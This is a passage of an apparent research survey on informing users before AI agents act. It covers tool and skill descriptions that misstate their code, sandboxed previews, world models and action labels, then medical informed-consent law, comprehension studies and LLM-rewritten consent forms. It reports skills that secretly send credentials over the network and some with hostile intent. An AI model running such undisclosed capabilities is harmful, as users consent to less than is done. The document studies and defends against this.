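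Agent skills have a similar problem. A skill is a package of written instructions, code and settings that a user installs to give an agent a new ability. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) points out that a skill's permission field restricts nothing, so the skill can access far more than it lists. Phone apps at least had to keep to the permissions they requested, because the operating system enforced them.

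### Comparing descriptions with code

*Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications* (Wen, 2026) traces the practice of comparing app descriptions with app behaviour to WHYPER, a 2013 system that checked whether an Android app's description explained why the app needed sensitive permissions. A year later, AutoCog extended the comparison to 45,811 apps. Both systems could compare the description with a list of permissions that Android enforced, but researchers who study agent skills have to work out from the code what a skill can do.

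Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, turned this into a comparison of two sets. They drew up a list of 29 capabilities, such as reading files or using passwords. For each skill, D is the set of capabilities its description declares, and A is the set they found in its code and instructions:

```
Undisclosed capabilities:   A \ D   (found, but not declared)
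Unused declarations:        D \ A   (declared, but not found)
```

Undisclosed capabilities matter more for consent, because the user has agreed to less than the skill can do. *SkillConsist* (2026) adds another kind of mismatch, in which the code contradicts a promise in the description.

| | Tools on Model Context Protocol servers | Agent skills |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Shi and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
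| Sample | 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers | 49,943 skills from the OpenClaw registry |
| With at least one mismatch | 9.93% of tools, 35.0% of servers | 80.0% of skills |

The two rates differ so much partly because the studies counted different things. Shi and colleagues checked whether a description as a whole matched the code. Wu and colleagues counted every capability that a description left out, including ordinary file handling that few users would want to read about. Their 80.0% is therefore a poor guide to how often a description omits something material. But some omissions were serious. The largest group, 11,870 cases, involved sending credentials such as passwords or keys over the network without disclosing it.

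Most mismatches between tool descriptions and code on the servers would not surprise a user in a harmful way. In the most common kind, at 35.4%, the description overstated what the code could do. One tool was described as giving local weather forecasts, but its code looked up exchange rates. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8% of the mismatches, or roughly 470 tools. Another 2,170 tools had no description at all.

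Most of these errors seem unintentional. A classifier used by Wu and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks attributed 81.1% of the deviations to developers' oversight and 18.9% to hostile intent. A scan for malicious skills could let through most of the unintentional deviations, although they would leave the user just as uninformed.

A language model can compare a description with code, but its answer depends on how the question is worded. When Shi and colleagues asked a model whether descriptions and code were consistent, it caught only 47.2% of the mismatches in a hand-checked sample. When they asked whether the two were inconsistent, it caught all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. Their checker asks both questions and has the model settle any disagreement between the answers, which raised detection to 97.5% with few false alarms.

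That figure is probably too high for the full collection. The checker had already flagged half of the 400 tools in the hand-checked sample. People found five mismatches among the 200 it had passed. At the same rate, it would have missed nearly 380 mismatches among the roughly 15,100 tools it passed overall. That means it would have found about 83% of all mismatches. This estimate is rough because it is based on only five errors.

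Reading code also can't show for certain what a skill will do in use, because suspicious code may never run. *SkillSentry* (2026) therefore tests skills in a decoy environment. It works out what the advertised task requires, runs the agent with and without the skill, and looks for actions that the skill causes but the task doesn't need.

An accurate description can still be too thin to be useful. In May 2026, Wen searched the specifications of 878 cybersecurity skills for phrases and headings that would help a reader know what to expect:

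| The specification included | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| The inputs, tools or evidence the skill relies on | 92.1% |
| The kind of result it produces | 63.0% |
| Limits on what it covers | 51.4% |
| An example task, sample or expected result | 19.0% |
| All of these | 2.3% |

Wen used rules to search for wording and did not test whether anyone understood it. Wen also did not check the rules against human coding, so the shares are approximate. The shortage of examples is still a practical problem, because an example lets a user try the skill on something harmless and compare the result with what the supplier promised. Wen looked more closely at six skills that analyse network traffic and found a concrete sample of output for one. For the other five, a reader typically had to open the code to learn what to type or what the skill would return.

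### Running the action without keeping the result

Programmers have long used dry runs, which show what a command would do without doing it. The simplest way to do one is to put `echo` in front of a command, so the shell prints the command instead of running it.

Terraform, a program that creates and changes cloud infrastructure from a written configuration, has a more capable preview. Its `plan` command compares the configuration with the existing infrastructure, lists the differences and ends with a count such as "1 to add, 0 to change, 2 to destroy". Where a value doesn't exist yet, such as an address the cloud provider will assign later, the plan shows "known after apply" instead of a guess. A user can save the plan and apply it exactly as saved later, but Terraform will not apply it if another Terraform operation has changed the recorded state since.

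A sandbox goes further because the command really runs, but without changing the user's files. *ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026) does this for shell scripts, using a method borrowed from a Linux program called `try`. The script reads the user's real files, but the system diverts its writes and deletions to a separate layer, which then records every file the script added, changed or removed. `try` shows the user a summary of this record and offers to commit the changes, which makes it very close to an approval prompt. ShellVis shows the changes line by line while the user is still writing the script.

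Seven people tried ShellVis, and all gave its sandboxing the top rating for helpfulness. Several said it made them more confident or more comfortable. All seven had at least a year's experience with shell scripts, and Horowitz and Heer warn against drawing conclusions about beginners. Their confidence also wasn't fully justified, because if a script gave a file's full path from the top of the disk, the command bypassed the sandbox and reached the original file.

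### A blank line in a list

One of the study's tasks shows what a trial run can catch. A web service has to delete the folders of users who have asked to close their accounts. The script, which resembles something a coding assistant might write, reads the names from a list:

```
cat users-to-delete.txt | while read LINE; do
  rm -rf "users/$LINE"
done
```

Suppose that the list contains "maria" and "tom" with a blank line between them, and that the service has 5,000 users.

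| Line in the list | Command that runs | What it deletes |
|---|---|---|
| maria | `rm -rf "users/maria"` | Maria's folder |
| (blank) | `rm -rf "users/"` | The whole `users` folder, with the other 4,999 users' folders |
| tom | `rm -rf "users/tom"` | Nothing, because Tom's folder has already gone |

The `-f` option suppresses complaints about missing files, so the script would finish without an error message.

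"Delete the folders of users who closed their accounts" fairly describes the script's purpose, but it leaves out the 4,998 other people whose folders would also be deleted. A model that read only the script would probably describe it similarly, since the problem is in the list. A dry run with `echo` would print three commands, one with no name at the end. A programmer might notice the missing name among three commands but could easily overlook it among 300.

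After a trial run on a copy, software could count the missing folders and write: "Your list names 2 users. This would delete the folders of all 5,000." A user can understand this without knowing the shell. The count matters because a full record of changes can be as hard to read as the code. ShellVis shows one pass through a loop at a time, and several participants noticed that they could miss something odd in a pass that wasn't on the screen.

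### What a trial run leaves out

ShellVis copies files, but a script can also contact other computers, and there is no general way to simulate how they will respond. The prototype lets these requests through, so previewing a script that emails customers would send the emails.

For such cases, Horowitz and Heer propose, but have not tested, having the software stop before the request and show the user the request's intended effect. The user could then cancel the request, allow it, or type in the reply they expect so that the trial can continue.

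An email preview can show the recipients, text and attachments, but not whether a recipient will forward the message, take offence or act on it. A preview of Muse's messages to the keyboard buyer could not have predicted the negative rating. It would have shown Robb that the messages gave out his address and accepted a price, which would have been enough for him to object.

Like a wallet's simulation, a preview can also go out of date, for example if someone adds photos to the shared folder while the user is reading the preview. `try` keeps the result closer to what the user saw by committing the changes it recorded, and Terraform rejects outdated plans for a similar reason. An agent working through someone else's website often can't do either, so it would have to check the folder again just before deleting it.

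### Predicting the next screen

An agent usually can't test a button on a copy of a website first, so researchers have built world models, which predict how a page or screen will change after an action. One system, WebDreamer, has a language model predict from a screenshot and a proposed operation which elements will appear, disappear or change. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) adapts WebDreamer's instructions from web pages to whole desktops. *DynaWeb* (2026) works from a text outline of the page. It predicts a description of the changes, then applies them to the outline to produce the next page. The model would learn less from predicting the whole page, presumably because most of a page stays the same.

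A description of changes resembles the explanation a user needs, but it covers only the screen, so even a perfect prediction of the next page could leave out the most important effect. For the shared folder, a world model might correctly predict that the folder will disappear from the list and a confirmation message will appear, but not that the other three people's photos will disappear from screens the model has no access to.

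*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) tests predictions by having another language model choose which of two candidate pages each prediction matches. The model it trains scored higher overall than proprietary models, open models and earlier web world models. This shows progress in predicting pages, but guessing would be right half the time. The judge could also match a prediction to the correct page because it mentions the confirmation message, even if it misses a charge to the user's card. A test for consent would need to score deletions, payments and disclosures separately and count what the prediction left out.

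*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* reports that world models help little when agents already have tutorials. That result concerns how well agents perform tasks, so a world model's predictions might still help users understand what agents do.

### Labelling the kind of effect

Sorting actions by their consequences is a more modest form of prediction. Yan sorts them by type (such as reading, sending, deleting or spending), by whether the tool handles sensitive data such as health or financial records, and by whether they affect only the user's own environment or also other people, money or the physical world. Yan also cites Zhang and colleagues, who classify the actions of mobile agents by impact and reversibility. In the shared folder prompt, Yan's scheme would draw attention to the other people who share the folder, and classifying by reversibility would distinguish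 moving the folder to the trash from deleting it permanently.

Separately from the user study, Yan tested whether a language model could apply these labels. Yan gave the model each tool's name, description and list of arguments, and compared its labels with those of three human annotators on 100 tools that were new to the model.

| What the model had to label | Agreement with the annotators |
|---|---|
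| Every type of action, with none missing or added | 69.0% |
| The main type of action | 90.0% |
| Sensitive data | 77.8% |
| Effects beyond the user's own environment | 86.9% |

Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so agreement might be higher on a typical set. To see what the errors would mean in practice, Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The software failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Some deletion tools could therefore still work for a user who had forbidden deletions.

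The annotators read the same supplier text as the model and did not run the tools. If a weather tool secretly reported its queries, the annotators and the model could both label it a simple lookup, and the test would count that as a success. Errors in suppliers' descriptions are therefore not included in the 14%. The labels also describe whole tools, so they can't show that a particular folder is shared.

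### Telling the user what is missing

Yan's software sends a tool to the user for review when the model reports low confidence in its label. This only slightly reduced the share of forbidden tools that could run without review, from 14% to 11%, and it raised unnecessary prompts from 4% to 7%. Only 3 of the 120 tools in the full set fell below the confidence threshold, so the model reported high confidence in most of its wrong labels.

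Disagreement between a model's answers may be a better warning sign than its stated confidence. When Yan had the model label ten difficult tools ten times each, the action labels for five of them changed between runs, and not all five had low confidence scores. The labels for ten clear tools never changed. Shi and colleagues' two opposite questions produced conflicting answers for 38% of the tools in their hand-checked sample. An agent could treat such conflicts as a sign that its answer is unreliable, although this wouldn't catch a model that makes the same mistake every time.

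Sending the question to the user doesn't supply the missing fact. A person who sees an ordinary prompt can't tell that the software's prediction was uncertain, or which part of it was. WebDreamer's instructions make the uncertainty harder to report, because they require a prediction that is "as comprehensive and detailed as possible" and forbid any other output, which leaves no place to mark the prediction as a guess.

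Like the consent ledger, a prompt could instead show where each statement comes from and name what nobody has checked:

```
Delete the folder "Lake house"?

Before an agent asks for permission to delete something, it can check what the deletion would affect and tell the user where each fact came from. For example, it might tell the user that it just checked a shared folder and found that it holds 412 photos and that three other people use it. It might add that, according to the help page, the user can restore the folder for 30 days, and that it hasn't checked whether the other people have copies.

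                      [Delete folder]   [Keep folder]
```

The user can act on the last item by asking the other three before she answers. A generic warning such as "This action may have unintended effects" would fit every prompt, so people would soon stop reading it. The agent should also look up what it can before asking. If it can easily find out who shares the folder, it should do that rather than list it under "Not checked" and leave the work to the user.

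Sometimes the agent has no description to look up, as with the 2,170 tools that had none. If it also can't see the code or try the tool on a copy, an accurate prompt would be "I can't tell what this tool will change," and a user could reasonably answer no.

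## Consent to medical treatment

Doctors often have to ask for consent without knowing how a treatment will turn out. A surgeon may know that an operation seriously injures about one patient in a hundred, but not whether it will injure this patient. Since the 1950s, courts have argued over what doctors must tell patients about such risks, and researchers have tested how much of it patients take in.

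### The elements of consent

*Why 'understanding' of research may not be necessary for ethical emergency research* lists the usual requirements for valid consent: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, capacity and a decision. For a patient whose surgeon recommends a hip replacement, they look like this:

| Element | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | She is able to follow the information and weigh it | A strong painkiller has left her confused |
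| Disclosure | The surgeon explains the operation, its risks and the alternatives | The surgeon doesn't mention that the new joint can wear out |
| Understanding | She can say what may go wrong | She heard the warning but thinks it applies only to older patients |
| Voluntariness | She is free to refuse | Her son threatens to stop looking after her unless she agrees |
| Decision | She agrees to this operation | The hospital treats her silence as a yes |

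Ontario's Health Care Consent Act defines capacity as the ability to understand the relevant information and to appreciate the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding or not deciding. A patient can have that ability and still not understand what the surgeon tells her, because he speaks too fast or uses words she doesn't know.

Most of the famous court cases concern disclosure, partly because a court can establish what a doctor said more easily than what a patient understood years earlier.

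### From medical custom to the patient's point of view

Martin Salgo went into a California hospital with pain in his legs. His doctors injected dye into his aorta, the body's main artery, and took X-rays to look for a blockage. He woke the next day with his legs permanently paralysed, and said that nobody had warned him of the danger. In *Salgo v. Leland Stanford Jr. University Board of Trustees* (1957), the appeal court held that doctors breach their duty if they withhold facts that a patient needs for "an intelligent consent". The judgment brought the phrase "informed consent" into American case law. But the court let doctors use discretion in discussing risks, to avoid frightening patients, and did not explain how to tell which facts a patient needs.

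For some years, courts mostly answered that question by looking at what doctors usually did. In *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), the Kansas Supreme Court required the disclosures that a reasonable medical practitioner would make. English law had a similar rule from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a case about a patient injured during electroconvulsive therapy given without a muscle relaxant. Under the Bolam test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what he did. A doctor could therefore lawfully withhold a risk that doctors customarily did not disclose.

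The court in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) broke with custom. Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old clerk, had back pain, and his surgeon, William Spence, recommended spinal surgery. Spence did not mention that about 1% of such operations led to paralysis. He later testified that telling patients about this risk was not good practice because it might put them off surgery they needed. Canterbury fell from his hospital bed the day after the operation. Within hours he was paralysed from the waist down, and he never fully recovered.

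The federal appeals court in Washington held that the patient's right to decide sets the limits of the doctor's duty to disclose. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position, as the doctor knows or should know it, would likely consider the risk significant when deciding on the treatment. The court made exceptions for emergencies and for cases where the disclosure itself would harm the patient.

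Canterbury also had to show that the missing warning made a difference. Injured patients tend to believe they would have refused treatment, so the court asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided with full information. At the retrial, the jury found for Spence. By 2016, nearly half of US states judged disclosure from the patient's point of view, while many of the others still judged it by professional practice.

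British judges resisted for longer. In *Sidaway v Board of Governors of the Bethlem Royal Hospital* (1985), a surgeon had not told a patient about a less than 1% risk of paralysis, and she was paralysed. The House of Lords, then the highest court, rejected her claim.

Thirty years later, the UK Supreme Court changed the rule in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which makes a large baby more likely. Diabetic mothers had a 9–10% risk of the baby's shoulders getting stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't tell her this, because serious harm to the baby was much rarer and she believed most women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was deprived of oxygen for about 12 minutes and developed cerebral palsy.

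As Tan (2024) explains in *Medical negligence and disclosure of alternative treatments*, the judges departed from *Sidaway* and ruled that the Bolam test no longer governs a doctor's duty to advise. Doctors must take reasonable care to ensure that the patient knows of material risks. According to Inner Temple Library's *Still No(,) More Bolam Please* (2024), a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would attach significance to it, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. A slight loss of feeling in one fingertip might not matter to most people, but a surgeon who knows that her patient is a violinist has to mention it.

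The obstetrician's reason for staying silent became strong evidence against her, because a risk that would lead most women to choose differently is material almost by definition. Spence's reason had the same flaw. Both doctors may have been right about which choice was medically better, but they secured that choice by denying the patient a chance to disagree.

The judges also refused to set a percentage threshold, since whether a risk is material depends on how bad the outcome would be, how much the treatment could help and what the alternatives are. Doctors have to talk with the patient in terms she can follow, and they do not satisfy the duty by reciting technical details or collecting a signature.

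### Which alternatives a doctor must mention

*Montgomery* requires doctors to mention reasonable alternatives, because a patient can't weigh a treatment properly without knowing what else she could have. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that the doctor decides which alternatives are reasonable, provided a responsible body of medical opinion supports that judgment.

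Mr McCulloch, aged 39, went into hospital in March 2012 with chest pains, nausea and vomiting. A cardiologist, Dr Labinjoh, considered whether he had pericarditis, an inflammation close to the heart, but his symptoms did not fit the standard diagnosis. When she saw him again after his second admission, he said he had no chest pain. She did not prescribe anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen or mention them as an option. He went home on 6 April and died of a cardiac arrest the next day. His family argued that he would have taken the drugs, and lived, if she had told him about them.

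Some doctors would have prescribed the drugs, but a responsible body of medical opinion supported Dr Labinjoh's view. The judges unanimously found that she was not negligent. They explained the rule with an example in which a diagnosis has ten possible treatments. The doctor judges four of them reasonable, and responsible medical opinion supports ruling out the other six. The doctor must tell the patient about the four, with their advantages, disadvantages and material risks, and about having no treatment if that is reasonable too, but does not have to mention the other six.

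Doctors therefore rely on medical opinion to decide which options to present, but they must tell the patient what matters about those options from the patient's point of view. The judges reasoned that doctors should not have to offer treatments they consider wrong for the patient, and that listing every conceivable option would overwhelm the patient with information and leave doctors unsure of what the law requires.

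Those are good reasons for leaving out useless treatments, but in this case other competent doctors would have prescribed the omitted drug. A patient might well attach significance to a disagreement among cardiologists about how to treat his heart, and under *McCulloch* he may never learn of it.

### Putting the key information first

After something has gone wrong, courts decide whether the doctor told the patient enough beforehand. US rules for medical research regulate the consent form in advance, including what information it must present first. These rules don't apply to ordinary treatment, but the problem of excessive length is worst in consent forms for clinical trials.

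The Common Rule, a set of federal regulations from 1991, protects people who take part in research that US agencies support. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), it stayed almost unchanged until a major revision in 2017, and researchers had to follow the revised version from January 2019. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board, checks each study's plans for consent.

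Under the revised rule, a form must begin with a "concise and focused presentation of the key information" most likely to help people understand why they might or might not want to take part. The form as a whole must do more than list isolated facts. Researchers therefore have to choose the information that matters to the decision, because a complete form doesn't satisfy the rule if people can't use it.

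*Key Information and Facilitating Understanding in Informed Consent* (2024), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the Office for Human Research Protections, recommends that consent forms open with a section of no more than a few pages. The first page should list the most common and most serious risks where possible. If the section leaves out other risks, it should point to the page that lists them. To explain the alternatives to taking part, the draft suggests first describing the care the person would probably receive outside the study and then how the study differs.

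Some of the advice covers facts a standard list would miss. Researchers should consider which parts of the study are likely to differ from what a participant expects. They may also want to state risks to third parties at the start, for example if a participant in a gene therapy study could pass a virus to other people. If nobody knows whether a drug will shrink a tumour, or whether a smaller tumour would help participants live longer or better, the section should state both uncertainties.

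The draft also recommends putting each topic in its own bordered box. The supporting research tested formats for prescription drug information, so it is only indirect evidence about consent forms. Some people also would not consider "a few pages" concise.

More than two years later, the advice is still not final. In early 2026, the FDA and OHRP's *Draft Guidance* page both still presented it as a draft. The FDA's *OCMO Guidance Agenda* places it after the 2026 priorities, in a list of documents dated 2026–2027 in one place and 2027–2028 in another. In September 2022, the FDA also proposed adding the key-information requirement to its own regulations, but the Congressional Research Service reported in April 2026 that the proposal had not been finalised. The requirement therefore applies to research under the Common Rule, but not yet to privately funded drug trials that only the FDA regulates.

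### What people understand after consenting

The largest body of evidence comes from clinical trials. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, a 2015 systematic review, pooled studies in which researchers asked participants about the trials they had joined.

| Element | Participants who understood it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3 |
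| Nature of the study | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8 |
| Voluntary participation | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5 |
| Potential benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3 |
| Purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1 |
| Potential risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4 |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% | 55.3–75.7 |
| Alternative treatment after withdrawing | 64.1% | 53.7–73.4 |
| That the study compared treatments | 62.9% | 45.5–77.5 |
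| No therapeutic misconception | 62.4% | 50.1–73.2 |
| Able to name at least one risk | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0 |

A review found that more than a third of research participants showed signs of a therapeutic misconception, meaning they assumed that the researchers chose their treatment solely for their benefit, as their own doctor would. Participants had even more trouble understanding placebos (dummy treatments) and randomisation, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. Only just over half understood each of these, and the review found no improvement over 30 years.

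The intervals are wide, so small differences between rows are unreliable, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is large. A quarter of participants did not know they could leave, and nearly half could not name one thing that might go wrong.

The way researchers test understanding affects how much they find. Two thirds of participants understood the risks, as measured in various ways, but only 54.9% could name at least one. These figures come from different sets of studies and are only loosely comparable, but people generally find it easier to recognise a correct answer than to produce one. Someone who ticks "yes" next to "This drug can cause bleeding" may not have thought of bleeding when she decided whether to consent.

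In *The reality of informed consent*, Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021) reviewed studies of what participants understood. Most understood that taking part was voluntary and that they could withdraw, but only a small minority understood placebos, randomisation or the risks.

Patients can understand some parts of what they consent to much better than others. *Patients acceptance and comprehension to written and verbal consent (PAC–VC)* compared patients who consented after a conversation with patients who consented in writing, and scored their answers out of 100. Both groups scored only 33.3 on alternative treatments and 25 on blinding (keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment). On side effects, the conversation group scored 70.8 and the written group 33.3, but the written group did better on the purpose of the study. The groups seem to have been small, so single scores mean little.

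People can do better when the material is simple. In *Understanding Informed Consent*, people in Romania read a standardised consent scenario and scored 6.81 out of 8 on average. The researchers wrote the test for this study and had no validated cutoff for adequate understanding. Participants also had no treatment of their own to worry about.

*Struggling with extensive informed consent procedures for cancer trials* compared cancer patients in ordinary care with trial participants at the same hospital. Most reported that they understood well, and on average they rated the amount of information "just right", but 20% of each group could not name their diagnosis correctly. About 11% of the trial participants knew the trial's purpose only partially or not at all. *Any progress in informed consenting for cancer treatment?* similarly found that patients felt well informed but did much worse on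 factual questions. Older patients and those with less education understood less.

Some of these errors matter more than others. In that last study, some patients gave their diagnosis only as "cancer". A patient who can't name her exact type of tumour may still know that the treatment is meant to extend her life by some months and will make her ill. Another may know the name but think the treatment will cure her. A test that asked only for the diagnosis would score the second patient higher, even though she has misunderstood the fact her decision depends on.

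### Asking the patient to explain it back

In teach-back, the patient restates the plan in her own words. The doctor explains one part of it and then asks something like, "I want to check that I explained this clearly. What will you tell your husband about the risks?" If the patient leaves something out or gets it wrong, the doctor explains that part differently and asks again. The question is worded as a check on the doctor's explanation, so the patient is less likely to feel tested. "Do you understand?" is a much weaker check, since people say yes to be polite or because they don't know what they have missed.

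*Interventions to Improve Patient Comprehension in Informed Consent for Medical and Surgical Procedures* (Glaser, Nouri and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 60 attempts to improve patients' understanding. All three that used a conversation with teach-back or a quiz produced a statistically significant improvement, as did 11 of 13 interactive digital tools, 15 of 27 audiovisual tools and 6 of 14 written materials. These counts don't measure how large the improvements were, and the result for conversations comes from only three studies.

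Asking patients to repeat information back can improve their comprehension only modestly, despite the method's good reputation. In *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010), Fink, Prochazka and colleagues randomly assigned 575 surgical patients at US veterans' hospitals to a standard consent process or to the same process with a repeat-back step. Patients who repeated the information scored about 71% on comprehension, compared with 68% for the others.

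Average scores may understate how much teach-back helps an individual patient, though. If it reveals that a patient thinks her surgeon will operate on the other knee, correcting that belief matters more than raising her questionnaire score by several points. But teach-back can fail when a patient repeats the doctor's phrases without understanding them, so the doctor should ask her to explain in her own words.

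### Decision aids

A decision aid is a booklet, video or website for one decision, such as whether to have surgery for early prostate cancer. It sets out the options, including waiting where that is reasonable, with the likely benefits and harms of each. It also helps patients work out what they care about, for instance whether they would accept a higher risk of incontinence to lower the chance that the cancer spreads.

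*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, a Cochrane review by Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024), covered 209 trials with more than 107,000 participants. Compared with people who received usual care, those who used decision aids scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge. They were 1.94 times as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks when the aid gave them probabilities, and 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. Using an aid during a consultation made it about a minute and a half longer.

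The match between patients' choices and their values is the most useful of these results, because a patient can pass a test of facts and still choose a treatment that conflicts with what she wants. Usual care is a less demanding comparison than it sounds, because it sometimes included very little information.

Decision aids work best for choices that many patients face and that leave time to think. Someone has to collect the evidence, write the aid and keep it current, which is unlikely to happen for a rare disease. A patient with a burst appendix is also unlikely to get an aid, because treatment is urgent.

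### One risk in two formats

Patients often have to combine several probabilities, and most people do this badly. Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues (2007), in *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics*, used breast cancer screening as an example. A woman deciding whether to have a mammogram might read this:

- 1% of women in her group have breast cancer.
- If a woman has cancer, the test is positive 90% of the time.
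- If she doesn't have cancer, the test is still positive 9% of the time.

She wants to know what a positive result would mean. The correct calculation is:

```
P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09)
                     = 0.0090 / 0.0981
                     ≈ 9%
```

Few patients could do this in a waiting room. Natural frequencies give the same facts as counts of people from one group:

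| Of 1,000 women | Number | Positive test |
|---|---|---|
| With breast cancer | 10 | 9 |
| Without breast cancer | 990 | 89 |
| Total | 1,000 | 98 |

Of the 98 women with a positive test, 9 have cancer, or about 1 in 11. The reader no longer has to multiply, because the counts already reflect how rare the disease is. A woman who knows this before the test will still want a follow-up examination if it is positive, but she won't take the result as a diagnosis.

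Doctors need this help too. Before a training session, 21% of 160 gynaecologists picked the right answer to this problem, and many thought that nine in ten women with a positive result had cancer. After they learned to turn the percentages into counts, 87% got it right. The study had no comparison group, but the improvement was very large. McDowell and Jacobs (2017), in *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning*, found a smaller benefit across 20 years of research, with correct answers rising from about 4% to 24%. About three quarters of people still got the answer wrong when given counts, so it is safer to give them the final figure as well as the counts.

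Natural frequencies have no such advantage for a single risk. Readers can understand "Two per cent of patients get an infection" without calculating anything, and "20 in 1,000" may be harder to compare with another figure. In *Communicating Data About the Benefits and Harms of Treatment*, Woloshin and Schwartz (2011) tested several formats on almost 3,000 US adults and found that people understood simple percentages slightly better than natural frequencies. Doctors should therefore use natural frequencies where one probability depends on another, and the shortest clear wording elsewhere.

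### The case against relying on disclosure

Some critics think these improvements address the wrong problem. In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Manson and O'Neill object to treating information as something a doctor transfers to a patient until she has enough. What a patient agrees to depends on the description she has in mind. She may agree to "a blood test" and not to "an HIV test", even if the laboratory would run the same test under either name. Every action has endless true descriptions, so no form, however long, can make consent fully specific.

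Manson and O'Neill treat consent as a waiver. Cutting someone open is normally a serious wrong, and by consenting, a patient sets aside her objection to it for a particular purpose. For this to work, the doctor must communicate honestly and in terms the patient can understand, and she must be able to check what matters to her, but she doesn't need to know everything the doctor knows. In *Some Limits of Informed Consent* (2003), O'Neill proposed that patients should control how much information they receive and be able to withdraw their consent.

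US research rules don't always require consent to a specific study. According to the Congressional Research Service, the revised Common Rule lets people give broad consent to the storage of their tissue samples or data for later, unplanned studies. Researchers must describe the types of research that may follow, the material they might use, whether they might share it, and the kinds of institution that might do the work. Broad consent spares researchers from tracing thousands of donors for each new study, but a donor who would object to a particular project may never hear of it.

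*More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2014) covers required disclosures in medicine, lending and many other fields. For disclosure to work, lawmakers must pick the right facts, professionals must present them well, and ordinary people must read them, understand them and use them in a decision. If each of these five steps succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, disclosure would work only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The four-in-five rate is invented, but the example shows why fixing one weak step may change little.

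They also argue that people are given too much to read. A single form can overwhelm its reader, and even short forms add up when people meet them everywhere. Simplifying them often fails, in their view, because the underlying choice is complicated and cutting the text removes facts that someone needs. Many patients would also rather have good advice than make the decision themselves. Lawmakers can easily require disclosure in place of rules that would protect people better, and the signed form protects the professional.

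Poor disclosure may be a reason to improve disclosure. The FDA makes a similar assumption when it asks for key information first, and it cites a randomised study of consent in newborn research called *More Information, Less Understanding*. Trials of decision aids support this view, since the aids improved both what people knew and how well their choices fitted their values. However, a gain of 12 points leaves plenty of misunderstanding, and those aids took far more care to produce than a form that a hospital writes to satisfy a legal duty.

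Nadine Montgomery's case is a better answer to the sceptics. Her doctor withheld one fact that would have taken a sentence to explain and that she would have known how to use. Requiring doctors to disclose such facts can be worthwhile even if most patients forget most of what they hear. Ben-Shahar and Schneider could reply that court cases overrepresent this kind of failure, and that a rule written for her produces long forms for everyone else.

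Advice can't fully replace disclosure, because the person giving it may have different priorities from the patient. Montgomery's obstetrician gave advice that reflected her own view that a caesarean was not in most mothers' interests. Patients can still leave the choice to their doctor under *Montgomery*, since the judges did not require doctors to press information on someone who has said she doesn't want it.

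## Medical consent forms rewritten by language models

Since 2023, researchers have used language models to rewrite medical consent forms in plainer words. Writing an agent's approval prompt is a similar task, because the model must also explain a serious consequence accurately to someone without specialist training. Medical reviewers have the advantage of being able to compare the new text with an approved original.

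A rewritten consent form may be easier to read, better understood by its readers, or complete and correct. Studies often treat these outcomes as the same thing, but evidence for one does not establish the others.

### The first studies

In *Large Language Model−Based Chatbot vs Surgeon-Generated Informed Consent Documentation for Common Procedures*, Decker, Trang and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, write consent information from scratch. They asked it to explain the risks, benefits and alternatives of six operations at a sixth-grade reading level (about age 11). They compared its six texts with 30 that surgeons had written for real patients. Other surgeons scored the texts without knowing who or what had written them, giving 0 for incorrect information, 1 for absent, 2 for incomplete and 3 for complete.

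| | Surgeons | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| School grade needed, average of four formulas | 15.7 | 12.9 |
| Risks | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Benefits | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Alternatives | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Texts with an inaccurate element | 3 of 30 | 0 of 6 |

The paper concludes that the chatbot's texts were more readable, but the difference was not statistically significant, and none of the texts scored at or below a sixth-grade level on any formula. ChatGPT's advantage came from its descriptions of benefits and alternatives. On risks, ChatGPT and the surgeons both averaged below the score for "incomplete". Some surgeons had noted only that they discussed the risks with the patient, so ChatGPT was being compared against a low standard.

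Ali, Connolly and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the literacy gap for surgical consents*, started from existing forms instead:

1. They collected forms from 15 US academic medical centres. The forms were generic, covering matters common to all surgery without naming an operation.
2. They asked GPT-4 to convert each form to the average American reading level while preserving its content and meaning.
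3. Three physicians independently compared each new form with the original.
4. A lawyer who defends doctors in malpractice cases judged whether both versions were equally sufficient in law.
5. Software calculated the readability of both versions.

The median form length fell from 651 words to 483, and phrases such as "respiratory failure" became "losing ability to breathe". All four reviewers approved all 15 pairs, but they were co-authors of the paper, and they judged each form as a whole instead of scoring every risk in it.

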